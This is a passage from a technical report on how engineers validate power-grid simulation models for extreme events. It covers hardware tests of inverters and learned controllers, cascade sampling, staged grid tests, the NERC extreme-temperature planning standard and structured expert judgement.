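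*EMT Model Validation of a 2 MVA PV Inverter* (Shah, Koralewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a full-size conventional solar inverter. Power supplies that imitated solar panels fed the inverter, and a 7 MVA machine connected to it could impose any voltage the researchers chose. The setup had no simulated grid to react to the inverter, which avoided the stability problem but also removed the feedback between inverter and grid.

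The vendor's model followed the inverter closely through voltage dips of 10% to 60%. But after some of the dips, including a 50-millisecond dip of 60%, the real inverter disconnected while the model stayed connected. A voltage spike on the direct-current side, which the model did not show, caused the disconnection. In a second test, the engineers injected small ripples at many frequencies and found a poorly damped resonance at 5 to 6 Hz that was also missing from the model.

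Both errors arose because the settings in the power-supply model did not match those of the real power supplies. After Shah and colleagues corrected the settings, the model showed the resonance and disconnected after the 60% dip. The correction is more convincing than ordinary tuning because they had an independent reason for it and it removed errors in two different kinds of test. Even with an accurate controller model, a simulation can be wrong about whether a plant stays connected if it models the surrounding equipment incorrectly.

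A third error appeared only in severe tests, with sudden phase jumps of more than 20 degrees. These jumps saturated the inverter's transformer, which temporarily distorted the inverter's output. The original model left out this effect.

Engineers should set the acceptable error before they run the test, and it should depend on the decision. For the battery plants, $s$ is the fall in voltage when all forty absorb as much reactive power as they can. If the model's response is wrong by $\varepsilon$, as a fraction of that maximum, the simulated voltage will at first be wrong by $s\varepsilon$. Let $m$ be the gap between the predicted voltage and the level at which the next plant disconnects. The error has to satisfy

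$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{s}$$

With a gap of 0.02, the model's error must stay within 0.2 on the grid with $s = 0.10$ and within 0.1 on the grid with $s = 0.20$, so the same model can be good enough for one region and not for another. These limits are generous because errors can build up over later steps.

A model that wrongly predicts whether the inverter disconnects should fail validation, however small its average error. In the 60% dip, the model matched the inverter closely until the voltage recovered, so the average error over the dip alone would have looked very small. Across forty plants running the same policy, the same mistake could cause a simulation to miss the loss of 4,000 MW.

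Grid operators' validation rules vary in how specific they are. Shah and colleagues report that ERCOT has required plant owners since 2024 to compare their EMT models with real hardware in several tests, including voltage dips, phase jumps and frequency scans. The Australian operator's guidelines describe validation without specifying procedures or error measures.

Engineers also have to repeat the comparison after every change of firmware or policy. *Leveraging Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing to Improve Model Fidelity and Accuracy* (Ashok, 2025) lists problems that engineers found while testing a plant before it opened. Different versions of the plant controller responded differently to frequency. The power meters added delays varying from 30 to 200 milliseconds, which a planner who had only the controller's code would not have known about. Ashok works for a company that sells real-time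 simulators, but the problems are specific and similar to those in NERC's survey.

### Tests of learned controllers

Engineers have begun to test learned controllers on real hardware, but so far mostly in mild conditions. In *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation to hold an inverter's output voltage steady. The original neural network had 13,442 parameters and would have needed an estimated 33 microseconds per decision on a standard control chip, a third of the inverter's 100-microsecond control cycle, so they trained smaller networks to imitate it. The smallest had 487 parameters and needed an estimated 1.1 microseconds per decision.

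The smaller networks were tested on a kilowatt-scale inverter that supplied an electronic load, with no grid, real or simulated. When the load's resistance dropped from 200 to 50 ohms, the smallest network held current distortion to 3.4%, compared with 5.4% for a conventional controller, but its steady-state voltage error was larger, at 0.44% compared with 0.19%. The results are respectable for an ordinary change in load, but they don't show how the networks would perform during a grid fault.

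Yang and colleagues trained the small networks to imitate the large one, using examples mostly from steady operation and giving extra weight to moments when the voltage was changing quickly. Nothing in the training makes the small networks match the large one outside those examples. A planner who received the large network's weights could therefore model the controller incorrectly in an extreme state, and a test of the installed device would reveal the error.

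Other tests have a similar limit. *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025) connected a 25 kVA inverter, run by a controller derived from recorded data, to Munich's distribution grid. The inverter followed changes in its power targets, apart from a slight error in reactive power at the low setting. But engineers can't stage a severe fault on a city's grid to see how such a controller would respond.

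*A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) went further by including a voltage dip in a hardware-in-the-loop test. Its controller normally has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. To make it fast enough, the researchers left out the limits on current and voltage, which reduces the problem to a single matrix multiplication. This shortcut is valid only while current and voltage stay within those limits, and a severe dip is likely to push an inverter's current to its limit.

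The more extreme tests have taken place entirely in software. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) simulated a short circuit lasting 0.23 seconds. Without the neural controller, a converter lost synchronism after the fault; with it, the converter recovered. Malik used a simulated grid on which poor control often leads to cascading overloads. Nobody appears to have published a hardware-in-the-loop test that takes a learned controller into cascade conditions, although the equipment for one exists. *Development of deep reinforcement learning co-simulation platform* (2025) describes how to connect learned controllers to a real-time grid simulator, but its example is the routine problem of sharing generation between plants.

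### How many cases a laboratory can cover

A real-time test can't run faster than the events it represents. Suppose the battery controller has six inputs and engineers want to try ten levels of each. That makes a million combinations, and at 30 seconds each the tests take

$$10^6 \times 30\ \text{s} = 3 \times 10^7\ \text{s} \approx 347\ \text{days}$$

without any time for resetting the equipment. A seventh input would extend this to nine and a half years. Ten test benches would finish the six-input version in 35 days, but the vendor might have retrained the controller by then. Ten levels are also coarse. Between 0.95 and 1.20 times nominal voltage they are almost 0.03 apart, which is wide enough to hide a switch in behaviour.

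If engineers have a runnable copy of the controller, a better plan is to search the million cases in software, spread over many ordinary computers. They can then use the laboratory to check whether the copy behaves like the device on randomly drawn cases. By the formula used for clean operating records, 299 random cases without an unacceptable mismatch would put the mismatch rate below 1% with 95% confidence. At 30 seconds each, these tests take about two and a half hours.

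Independence is a much safer assumption here than it was for the forty plants' operating records, because the engineers choose the cases and reset the controller after each one. But a mismatch rate of 1% still allows 10,000 mismatches among the million combinations, and these may cluster where voltage and output are both high. Engineers would therefore also test the most dangerous cases from the software search, and others designed to be extreme.

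Testers can also search for thresholds. If a plant stays connected at 1.05 and disconnects at 1.15, a test at 1.10 halves the interval, and ten such tests narrow it to 0.0001. This works well for a conventional protection setting with a single threshold. But a neural network's output could reverse several times within the interval, and the search would find only one of those reversals.

### The half that is still simulated

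A closed-loop test uses a model of the grid that nobody has validated in extreme states. The Spanish panel's static models, for example, missed most of the voltage rise at Granada. A controller connected to a simulator with a similar error might never have received the voltage that would have made it disconnect. On the two invented grids in the previous section, the same controller would pass or fail depending on the value of $s$ entered in the simulator. Engineers can impose the extreme voltage directly, as Shah and colleagues did, and reliably measure the plant's first response, but they then have to leave out the grid's reaction to that response.

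The simulator also simplifies the equipment. Dennetière, Saad and Clerc describe RTE's preparations for testing replicas from the HVDC link between France and Spain in *Setup and performances of the real-time simulation platform*. Each converter contains many small modules with their own capacitors, too many to simulate one by one in real time. The model assumes that the capacitors in a group share the voltage equally, so engineers can't use it to test the controls that balance the capacitor voltages or the protection that acts when those voltages are unequal.

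A healthy controller in a laboratory also lacks the defects of installed equipment, such as the faulty protection at McNary in 1996. Vogel cites NERC data in which 5% to 8% of protection operations were incorrect, mainly because of wrong settings, hardware faults and communication failures. A replica with the right settings and new wiring will usually operate correctly, so a planner has to add these failures separately. When only the controller is real, the test also leaves out overheating and physical damage unless somebody has included them in the model.

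For a cascade study, the main limitation of these tests is how few devices they include. Patekar, Kabalan and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration of 17 Industry-Grade Controllers and Relays*, connected eleven generator and battery controllers and six protective relays to five linked simulators. They raised the load from 200 to 400 kW in steps and changed the units' power targets, and the controllers shared the load without oscillating. They simulated no faults, and they had to adjust parameters to keep the controllers from tripping. That adjustment was reasonable for their demonstration but would defeat the purpose of a cascade test.

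For the battery plants, engineers could connect one real controller and represent the other thirty-nine with copies of the vendor's file. The real device would supply only 2.5% of the fleet's response, so the result would depend mainly on the copies. If the file has matched the device in both random and dangerous cases, the copies are a reasonable way to represent the software. They would still need realistic differences in meter delays, sensor errors and protection settings, which engineers can learn only by inspecting the other thirty-nine plants.

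## What can invented extreme scenarios validate?

Even with a copy of the controller that matches the real device, planners have to invent the extreme states they simulate, because the operating record contains none. An invented scenario can show what a model predicts under stress, but it can validate the model only if the correct outcome is known from a source outside the model.

### Building an extreme scenario

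The simplest way to invent an extreme scenario is to remove equipment from the simulated grid. Planning rules generally require a grid to survive the loss of any one major component, and of certain pairs, so an extreme scenario removes more than that. Kang (2025), in *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, compares North American planning standards and gives wildfires, hurricanes and the loss of a gas pipeline as examples of "extreme events" in the main standard. If a simulated grid fails in one of that standard's ordinary events, planners have to write a plan to fix it, but for an extreme event they only have to identify possible actions.

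A grid with 2,345 lines has about 2.7 million pairs of lines and 2.1 billion sets of three. Planners have to choose among these combinations, and they tend to choose ones that already worry them.

Planners can also start from the weather. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often something will exceed the highest value on record. Under fairly broad conditions, the maximum of a long block of data, such as the hottest day of each year, follows one family of curves, whatever the distribution of ordinary days. For long periods, the temperature that the yearly maximum exceeds once in $T$ years on average is approximately

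$$x_T = a + \frac{b}{\xi}\left(T^{\xi} - 1\right)$$

where $a$ is the location of the curve, $b$ its spread, and $\xi$ the shape of its tail. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $a + b\ln T$.

Suppose $a$ is 38°C and $b$ is 1.5°C. With $\xi = 0$, the 20-year temperature is 42.5°C and the 1,000-year temperature is 48.4°C. With $\xi = -0.2$, they are 41.4°C and 43.6°C. The two curves differ by almost 5°C at 1,000 years, but forty years of data contain only about two years above the 20-year level, so it is hard to tell from them which curve is right.

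The theory also assumes that the process producing the extremes doesn't change. This is doubtful for temperature in a warming climate, and more doubtful for voltage, because the controllers help determine how high it goes. Even if we could estimate perfectly how often the voltage reaches 1.15 times nominal, we still wouldn't know how the forty battery plants respond at that level.

### Synthetic grids

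Models of real grids are often confidential, so researchers build synthetic grids, fictitious networks that imitate real ones. In *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Power Grids*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues used one with 2,000 buses that covers the same area as the main Texas grid. They took the generators' dynamic models from real cases and tuned them. Then they simulated the loss of every possible pair of the 100 lines carrying the most power, in 4,950 runs of up to 50 simulated seconds each.

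Of these runs, 3,906 finished, and only 19 of those had no further failures. The median run lost 33 lines but only 4.6 MW of demand, while the worst lost 11,726 MW. In the utility log that Dobson and colleagues analysed, 84% of cascades stopped with the first outages. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues deliberately removed heavily loaded lines, but a grid where removing such a pair causes further failures 99.5% of the time is probably more fragile than a real one.

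How the other 1,044 runs are treated could matter more. Liu and colleagues left them out, and the finished runs lost 481 MW on average. The average over all 4,950 runs would be about 380 MW if every unfinished run had ended with no loss, and about 14,500 MW if every one had ended in a total blackout. Neither is likely, but as with the runs that failed in Song and colleagues' simulator, some of the unfinished runs may have represented collapsing grids.

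A synthetic grid is good for testing a program or method because anyone can download it and repeat the work. It is much weaker evidence about a particular region because its protection settings are invented, and NERC's survey found that planners often had the wrong settings even for real plants.

### Sampling rare cascades

Planners can also let the program draw failures at random and count how often they grow into a cascade. This gives a probability, but rare cascades need a lot of runs. If a simulated cascade has probability $p$ and the program makes $N$ independent runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by $p$) is

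$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

For $p = 1/10{,}000$ and a relative error of 10%, $N$ has to be about one million. Only about 100 of those runs will contain the cascade. At one minute per run, a single processor would need almost two years.

Importance sampling reduces this work by making failures more likely in the simulation and then correcting for the change. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i I_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{f(z_i)}{g(z_i)}$$

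Here $z_i$ is the sequence of failures in run $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the run ends in a cascade of the chosen size and 0 otherwise. The probability of the sequence is $f$ in the original model and $g$ in the modified one. The weight $w_i$ is small when the sequence is much more likely in the modified model than in the original.

Suppose a cascade requires four lines to fail in turn, each with probability 0.1. Its probability is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. If the planner raises each probability to 0.5, the cascade occurs in 6.25% of runs, and each occurrence gets a weight of $0.0001/0.0625 = 0.0016$. In 1,500 runs the planner should see about 94 cascades, and the estimate is

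$$\frac{94 \times 0.0016}{1{,}500} \approx 0.0001$$

Those 1,500 runs give the same 10% error as a million plain ones. The reduction is this large because the example has only one path to a cascade and the planner knew which failures to make more likely.

In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016) measured how much weighting reduces the number of runs needed on a 300-bus test grid with 24,000 MW of demand. They used a simplified version of the OPA blackout model and multiplied the components' failure probabilities by a constant factor, up to a cap. For losses below 1,000 MW, 2,000 weighted runs gave almost the same probabilities as 50,000 plain runs. The weighted runs also produced losses of up to 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability of nearly 1 in 100 million, while the plain runs produced none above 1,000 MW.

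A larger factor helps find rare, large losses but can make estimates for smaller losses less precise. When Guo and colleagues doubled the failure probabilities, they found losses above 2,000 MW, with a probability near $10^{-16}$, but their estimates for losses below 600 MW were less precise than with smaller factors. They found a similar pattern on a real provincial grid in China with 1,122 buses. The variance of the weighted estimate was one-twentieth that of the plain estimate for losses above 3,000 MW, but somewhat larger than that of the plain estimate for losses above 1,000 MW.

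Estimates for the rarest events also need care because they can depend on very few runs. In a sample of 2,000, a single run with a weight of 0.00002 is enough to produce an estimate of 1 in 100 million. If an important path is rare even under the modified probabilities, the sample may miss it completely. The estimate will then be too low, and its calculated error may be misleadingly small.

### A precise estimate of the model's probability

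Importance sampling estimates the probability of a cascade in the model. If the model of the controller is wrong, even a precise estimate will be wrong for the real system.

The probability of $10^{-16}$ shows how far the two can diverge. If a real grid faced one such random draw every day, the event would happen on average once every 27 trillion years, or roughly 2,000 times the age of the universe. That is not credible for a real grid, where a wrong setting or a mechanism missing from the model is far more likely to cause a loss of that size.

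For the forty battery plants, suppose a planner simulates controller A, which absorbs reactive power at high voltage, and finds that a disturbance causes a cascade with a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000. The planner also sees a 1% chance that the plants really behave like controller B, which supplies it and would make the probability 1 in 10. The overall probability is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0011$$

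This is eleven times the simulated figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the controller model is wrong. A billion more runs with controller A wouldn't change that part. Evidence that lowered the 1%, such as a laboratory test of the device at 1.15, would help much more.

*Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Subramanyam, Roth and colleagues, 2020) proposes using modelled probabilities in daily operation. The method calculates how often random fluctuations in demand and generation would overload a line, and the operator sets a limit on that rate. In the paper's example, an operator chooses between $10^{-6}$ failures per second, or one every 12 days, and $10^{-15}$ failures per second, or one every 32 million years.

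On a 118-bus test grid, operating points chosen in this way made long simulated cascades much less likely and cost only slightly more. This ranking of operating points could be useful even if the rates are wrong, since many of the model's errors affect every operating point. But the figure of 32 million years depends on assuming that the fluctuations are normally distributed, and on a failure calculation that considers only overloaded lines. An operator shouldn't use it to decide whether a new controller is safe.

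### Hiding the extremes of a detailed simulator

To test extrapolation, researchers need extreme cases with known answers. They can get these by treating a detailed simulator as if it were reality. They hide its extreme states, tune a simpler model on the rest, and score the simpler model's predictions for the hidden states.

Climate scientists evaluate prediction methods with "perfect model" tests, in which one climate model's output stands in for the real climate. They give the method only the simulated past, then compare its prediction with the simulated future, which they already have.

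For the battery plants, such a test might use the invented grid on which full absorption by all forty plants lowers the voltage by 0.10. The planner builds two detailed simulators, one with controller A and one with controller B, and neither controller can go beyond full absorption or full supply. The simpler model is a straight line, tuned only on disturbances that would take the voltage to 1.05 or less. The plants remove 37.5% of any rise in those cases, so the simpler model applies that percentage to every rise.

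| Voltage if the plants did nothing | Simpler model | Simulator with A | Simulator with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.013 | 1.013 | 1.013 |
| 1.05 | 1.031 | 1.031 | 1.031 |
| 1.10 (hidden) | 1.063 | 1.063 | 1.200 |
| 1.15 (hidden) | 1.094 | 1.094 | 1.250 |

The simpler model passes perfectly if the simulator contains A and fails badly if it contains B. A planner who ran only the test with A would conclude that extrapolation works. The test is more informative with many simulators that differ in their controllers, delays and protection. If the simpler model gets 16 out of 20 right, this kind of extrapolation fails fairly often even in simulations where the scorer can see everything. But that 80% score applies only to those twenty simulators, and the real grid may not resemble any of them.

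Researchers have compared simple models with detailed ones, but usually without withholding the extreme cases. In *A Kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Simulating Cascading Transmission Line Failure*, Roth, Barajas-Solano and colleagues derived a formula for how often random fluctuations push a line past its limit, and checked it against simulations of the grid's full dynamics. The theory behind the formula is most accurate when fluctuations are very small and failures very rare, which is also when direct simulation produces the fewest failures for comparison. Because the formula and the simulations start from the same equations, their agreement is closer to verification than to validation.

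Song and colleagues compared two simulators on the Polish grid and found that they agreed less as cascades went on. This result gives a rough idea of what a hidden-extreme test might show, but they didn't tune the simple simulator on mild cases, which might have improved its score.

### Staged tests on real grids

In a staged test, engineers record a prediction of how a real grid, or part of one, will respond to a disturbance, then cause the disturbance and compare the response with the prediction. A match is stronger evidence than agreement between simulators, because the real equipment includes mechanisms that nobody put into the model.

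Microgrids, which are small local networks, make this relatively cheap. *Experimental Validation of a Dynamic Equivalent Model for Microgrids* (2021) reports tests on a real one with a conventional generator, two batteries, a solar plant and some loads. A simplified model used changes in voltage and frequency at the connection point to calculate the change in the power that the microgrid exchanges there. It accurately reproduced the measurements in ten scenarios covering three configurations of the equipment. The tests also showed that the model could easily be adapted from one configuration to another. A planner would still have to know that the configuration had changed, and the paper leaves automatic updates after such a change for future work.

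Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, went further by making part of its transmission grid unstable. A 400 km stretch of the west coast has more than 5 GW of wind power but very little demand and few conventional generators. Wind turbine controls can start to oscillate when the turbines are weakly connected to the rest of the grid. Fingrid disconnected two 400 kV lines while the wind was low, which left about 1,600 MW of wind capacity on a very weak connection. As the wind picked up, the voltage began to oscillate, and the operators stopped the oscillation by reconnecting the lines.

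Korhonen, Partinen and Mäkihannu report in *Performing Grid Test to Validate Simulation Models and Converter-Driven Stability Phenomena* that the measured oscillations matched those in Fingrid's EMT model "relatively closely". This is unusually good evidence because the test put real turbines into the kind of state that planners can normally only simulate. The test was possible because the instability grew with the wind and the operators had a quick way to end it. A cascade of plants disconnecting within seconds would give operators much less time to intervene.

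The Baltic states ran a larger test in February 2025, when they left the grid they had shared with Russia and Belarus. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania operated on their own for about 29 hours before they joined the continental European grid. According to Kutjuns (2025), they had 3,285 MW of demand at the moment of separation, and their rotating machines stored about 30,700 megawatt-seconds of energy. If a grid with stored energy $E$ and a nominal frequency $f_0$ suddenly loses generation $\Delta P$, its frequency initially falls at a rate of

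$$\frac{\Delta P\, f_0}{2E}$$

With the Baltic figures, a loss of 300 MW would make the frequency start to fall at about 0.24 Hz per second. A planner can calculate this beforehand and compare it with a recording. The frequency over the next few seconds is a harder test, because it depends on how the plants' controllers respond.

The operators switched generators on and off during the test and monitored the frequency. *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful*, an announcement by the Latvian grid operator AST, adds that a unit at Lithuania's Elektrėnai power station disconnected unexpectedly and that supply stayed stable. An unplanned event like this can be especially useful for validation because nobody could prepare the equipment for it. But a stable supply mainly shows that the grid had enough reserves. To validate a model, engineers also need to compare the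 predicted frequency with the recorded one. *Technical challenges related to the synchronization process of the Baltic States* (2026) describes how engineers used on-site tests to validate models of individual generating units and calculated how much inertia the region needs to run as an island.

Live tests can go wrong. ESS News' *Testing fault at 100 MW battery disrupts Estonia–Finland power link* reports that a new battery near Tallinn, the same size as one of the forty invented plants, caused oscillations during its final connection tests. The oscillations disconnected the direct-current cables to Finland, and the line between Poland and Lithuania temporarily carried twice its rated 500 MW to cover the shortfall.

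A careful version would isolate two or three of those plants on a section of the grid with no customers and raise the voltage towards 1.15 in small steps. This would show how real controllers affect one another through a real network, which a laboratory test of one device can't show. The isolated section would respond differently from the whole region, so the test could validate the model of how the plants interact but not its prediction for all forty.

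### Planning rules for extreme heat and cold

North American regulators already require planners to study one kind of invented extreme. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1) requires planners in each weather zone to agree on one heat event and one cold event. They must consider at least 40 years of temperature data, and each event must be among the 20 most extreme, ranked by the three-day average of daily highs or lows across the zone.

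This is less extreme than it sounds, because twenty events in forty years is one every two years on average. Planners could therefore comply by choosing a fairly common kind of event. The standard doesn't require them to extrapolate beyond the record with extreme value theory. FERC's June 2023 order, which led to the standard, had also allowed events based on meteorological projections. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) explains that NERC worked with climate specialists and used publicly available modelled data to develop its benchmark events.

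The invented part is the state of the grid. Planners combine the weather with a future year's demand, power stations and lines, then adjust all of these for the temperature. They also build a second version of each case that changes generation, demand or power transfers. They simulate both versions with nothing broken, with one large component lost, and with certain pairs lost, such as two circuits on the same towers. If the grid fails in the main version with nothing broken or with one component lost, they must write a plan to correct the failure. If the grid fails only after a pair is lost, or only in the second version, they must consider possible actions.

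A note in the standard's table of events is important for learned controllers. It requires planners to simulate the removal of everything that protection and other controls "are expected to automatically disconnect". For the battery plants, it is uncertain what the controls will disconnect, and simulating a more extreme temperature doesn't resolve that. Each organisation also writes its own criteria for whether a simulated result counts as a cascade.

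The standard is in force, but most of its requirements aren't yet. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 April 2026 and also lists new standards on validating dynamic models and system models. So far, planners only have to settle who is responsible for what. According to Kang's schedule, they must choose events and build cases starting in April 2028, and run the simulations and write corrective plans starting in April 2030. ERCOT plans to finish its first study by December 2029. IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-008-1* sets each stage three months later in Ontario.

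### Mechanisms that nobody included

The most serious objection to invented scenarios is that their writers leave out whatever they haven't imagined. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that every simulation technique includes only some of the mechanisms that can take part in a cascade. A planner who wrote scenarios only from earlier European blackouts would have missed the 2025 overvoltage cascade in Spain and Portugal.

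Broader sampling can partly answer this objection, because it can find unexpected combinations of mechanisms already in the model, such as a delayed voltage reading at one plant during a telecoms failure at another. Planners can vary the controllers' responses as well as the weather and the failures, so some runs contain something like controller B even if nobody suspects it. Automated searches for harmful controller behaviour can find dangerous cases faster than random draws, but they too are limited to what the simulation can represent.

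Planners can estimate how likely another run of the model is to show a new kind of cascade. Suppose they sort 2,000 random runs by how each cascade developed, and 12 patterns appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next run will show a new pattern at about 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%. A low figure is a good reason to stop sampling that model, but it gives no information about mechanisms the model leaves out. For example, a program that doesn't model reactive power will never produce an overvoltage cascade, however many times it runs.

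For those mechanisms, planners can simulate the consequence without specifying the cause, for example by disconnecting any number of the forty battery plants at the worst moment. To survive the loss of all forty, the region would have to withstand a loss 1,500 MW above its present limit of 2,500 MW. This calculation doesn't estimate how likely such a loss is, and it still relies on the model of the rest of the grid. But it applies equally to a software fault, a bad update, a false measurement or a cause that nobody has listed.

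## Can experts supply what the data lack?

Planners can simulate the loss of all forty battery plants without knowing its cause, but the simulation doesn't give the probability of that loss. If records and tests don't either, planners can ask people who know the system, using a formal procedure called structured expert judgement. Each expert gives probabilities and ranges. Analysts score the experts on questions with known answers and combine the estimates using a rule that everyone accepted beforehand.

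### The probability of a whole-system blackout

Bell, Bedford and colleagues (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, used the procedure to estimate how likely a large power system is to shut down completely. They believed the procedure had not been applied to power system resilience before. No simulation then in use included all the significant factors that determine whether a disturbance grows into a total blackout, such as whether control-room staff notice the problem in time.

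They expected engineers to find it very hard to judge the probability of a total shutdown directly, so they broke the question into an event tree, a diagram of the steps that lead there. The tree starts from four conditions: low frequency, low voltage, overloads and oscillations. What follows depends on whether operators correct the condition, whether it grows into a cascade, and whether automatic defences can still stop the collapse. In simplified form, the expected number of shutdowns per year is

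$$\lambda = \sum_k f_k\,u_k\,c_k$$

where $f_k$ is how often condition $k$ occurs in a year, $u_k$ is the probability that operators fail to correct it, and $c_k$ is the probability that the uncorrected condition ends in a shutdown. Suppose serious low frequency occurs twice a year, operators fail to correct it 5% of the time, and 2% of those failures end in a shutdown. This branch then contributes 0.002 shutdowns a year, or one every 500 years.

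Grid records can supply $f_k$, but $u_k$ and $c_k$ come mostly from experts, and each combines many factors. Bell and colleagues asked about "cascades leading to" an outcome without specifying which equipment failed or why, so the experts had to account for weather, human error and faulty protection themselves. This kept the number of questions manageable, but two experts could give the same probability while imagining quite different cascades.

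Several international experts reviewed the tree and the draft questions. Eleven others, including network operators, protection specialists, a power station operator and an academic, then met for a day and a half. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). As Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, experts study the problem separately and give a private estimate. They then get feedback, discuss the question with a facilitator, and give a second anonymous estimate. Analysts combine these second estimates. Bell and colleagues also had the group discuss each question before the first round, so even the first estimates were not fully independent.

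On one question, three experts changed their best estimates significantly between the rounds, after the discussion. On another, the group reached no consensus, and two experts made their ranges much wider. On a third, one expert's answer stayed far from those of the other ten. Bell and colleagues got a fairly clear answer even to the question without consensus when they weighted the experts by performance. But that clarity depends on the weights, so the answer is only as reliable as the evidence for them.

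The results are confidential. The published charts show the experts' estimates for three questions but not the questions themselves, so outsiders can't compare the estimates with later events. Bell and colleagues reported that perhaps the most important judgement was whether operators would succeed in relieving a stressed grid, and that this judgement depended heavily on experience of running a grid. They also concluded that a day and a half was too short, and that experts unfamiliar with probabilities found the questions difficult.

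### Cooke's classical model

Bell and colleagues combined the estimates using the classical model, a method developed by Roger Cooke. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains it in detail. For each question, an expert gives three values, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities $p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$.

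Some of the questions are calibration questions, whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. Over many such questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 5% of the true answers in the lowest interval, 45% in the next, and so on. Let $s_l$ be the share of $M$ true answers that actually fall in interval $l$. The mismatch is

$$r = 2M\sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \ln\frac{s_l}{p_l}$$

The statistical accuracy score $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch of at least $r$ by chance. Analysts calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero indicates that the true values don't fall within the expert's ranges at the rates the expert stated.

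An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. Analysts set an overall range for each question, such as 0 to 100 for a percentage. If interval $l$ takes up a fraction $q_l$ of that range, then

$$I = \sum_{l=1}^{4} p_l \ln\frac{p_l}{q_l}$$

This is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range, and it rises as the expert concentrates it. After averaging $I$ over the questions, analysts give expert $i$ the weight

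$$w_i = \frac{C_i I_i}{\sum_j C_j I_j}$$

They can also set a cutoff for $C$ and give a weight of zero to everyone below it. In the optimised version, they choose the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score.

In this invented example, two experts, Anna and Ben, answer ten calibration questions. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the estimates in the table give each expert's average information score.

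| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Statistical accuracy $C$ | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Estimates for a typical percentage | 10, 30, 60 | 20, 25, 30 |
| Information $I$ | 0.41 | 1.78 |
| $C \times I$ | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Weight | 65% | 35% |

Anna's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because ten answers can't be split exactly into shares of 5% and 45%. Ben expected to miss one answer in ten and missed four, but he regains part of the weight because his ranges are narrow.

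Analysts then mix the two probability distributions in these proportions. For the percentage in the table, the mixture has 5%, 50% and 95% values of 11, 27 and 59. Equal weights would give 11, 26 and 59, so the weights hardly matter here. The method of combining matters more, because averaging the experts' values at each of the three levels would give 15, 28 and 45, which leaves out much of Anna's uncertainty.

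The weights can also be sensitive to a single answer. If Ben had missed one more answer, on the high side, his accuracy score would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.014 and his weight from 35% to 7%. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences among scores above about 0.05, but the formula uses those differences in full.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Scoring experts is worthwhile because most of them do badly. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had accuracy scores below 0.05. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports about the same share for 530 experts in 49 later studies. Combined estimates do much better. Only 6.7% of the 222 combinations that Hanea and Nane examined scored below 0.05, although two-thirds of the combinations were scored on the same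 questions used to set their weights.

Researchers disagree more about whether unequal weights improve on a plain mixture. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and whether it still performs well on questions that were not used to set the weights. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights on the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than the plain mixture in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be about a 21% chance of a result at least that favorable to performance weights.

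Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but objected to the method because removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, and those weights are then used to predict its answer. Cooke instead split the questions in half, and performance weights did better in 20 of 26 runs. The objection is reasonable, but the 26 runs came from only 13 studies, so they are not 26 independent trials.

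In a later, larger analysis, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the result on the other 20%. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, by a typical factor of 1.63. The gain came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, though a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5.

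Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance, by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty, but it is harder to identify them from a few questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the split.

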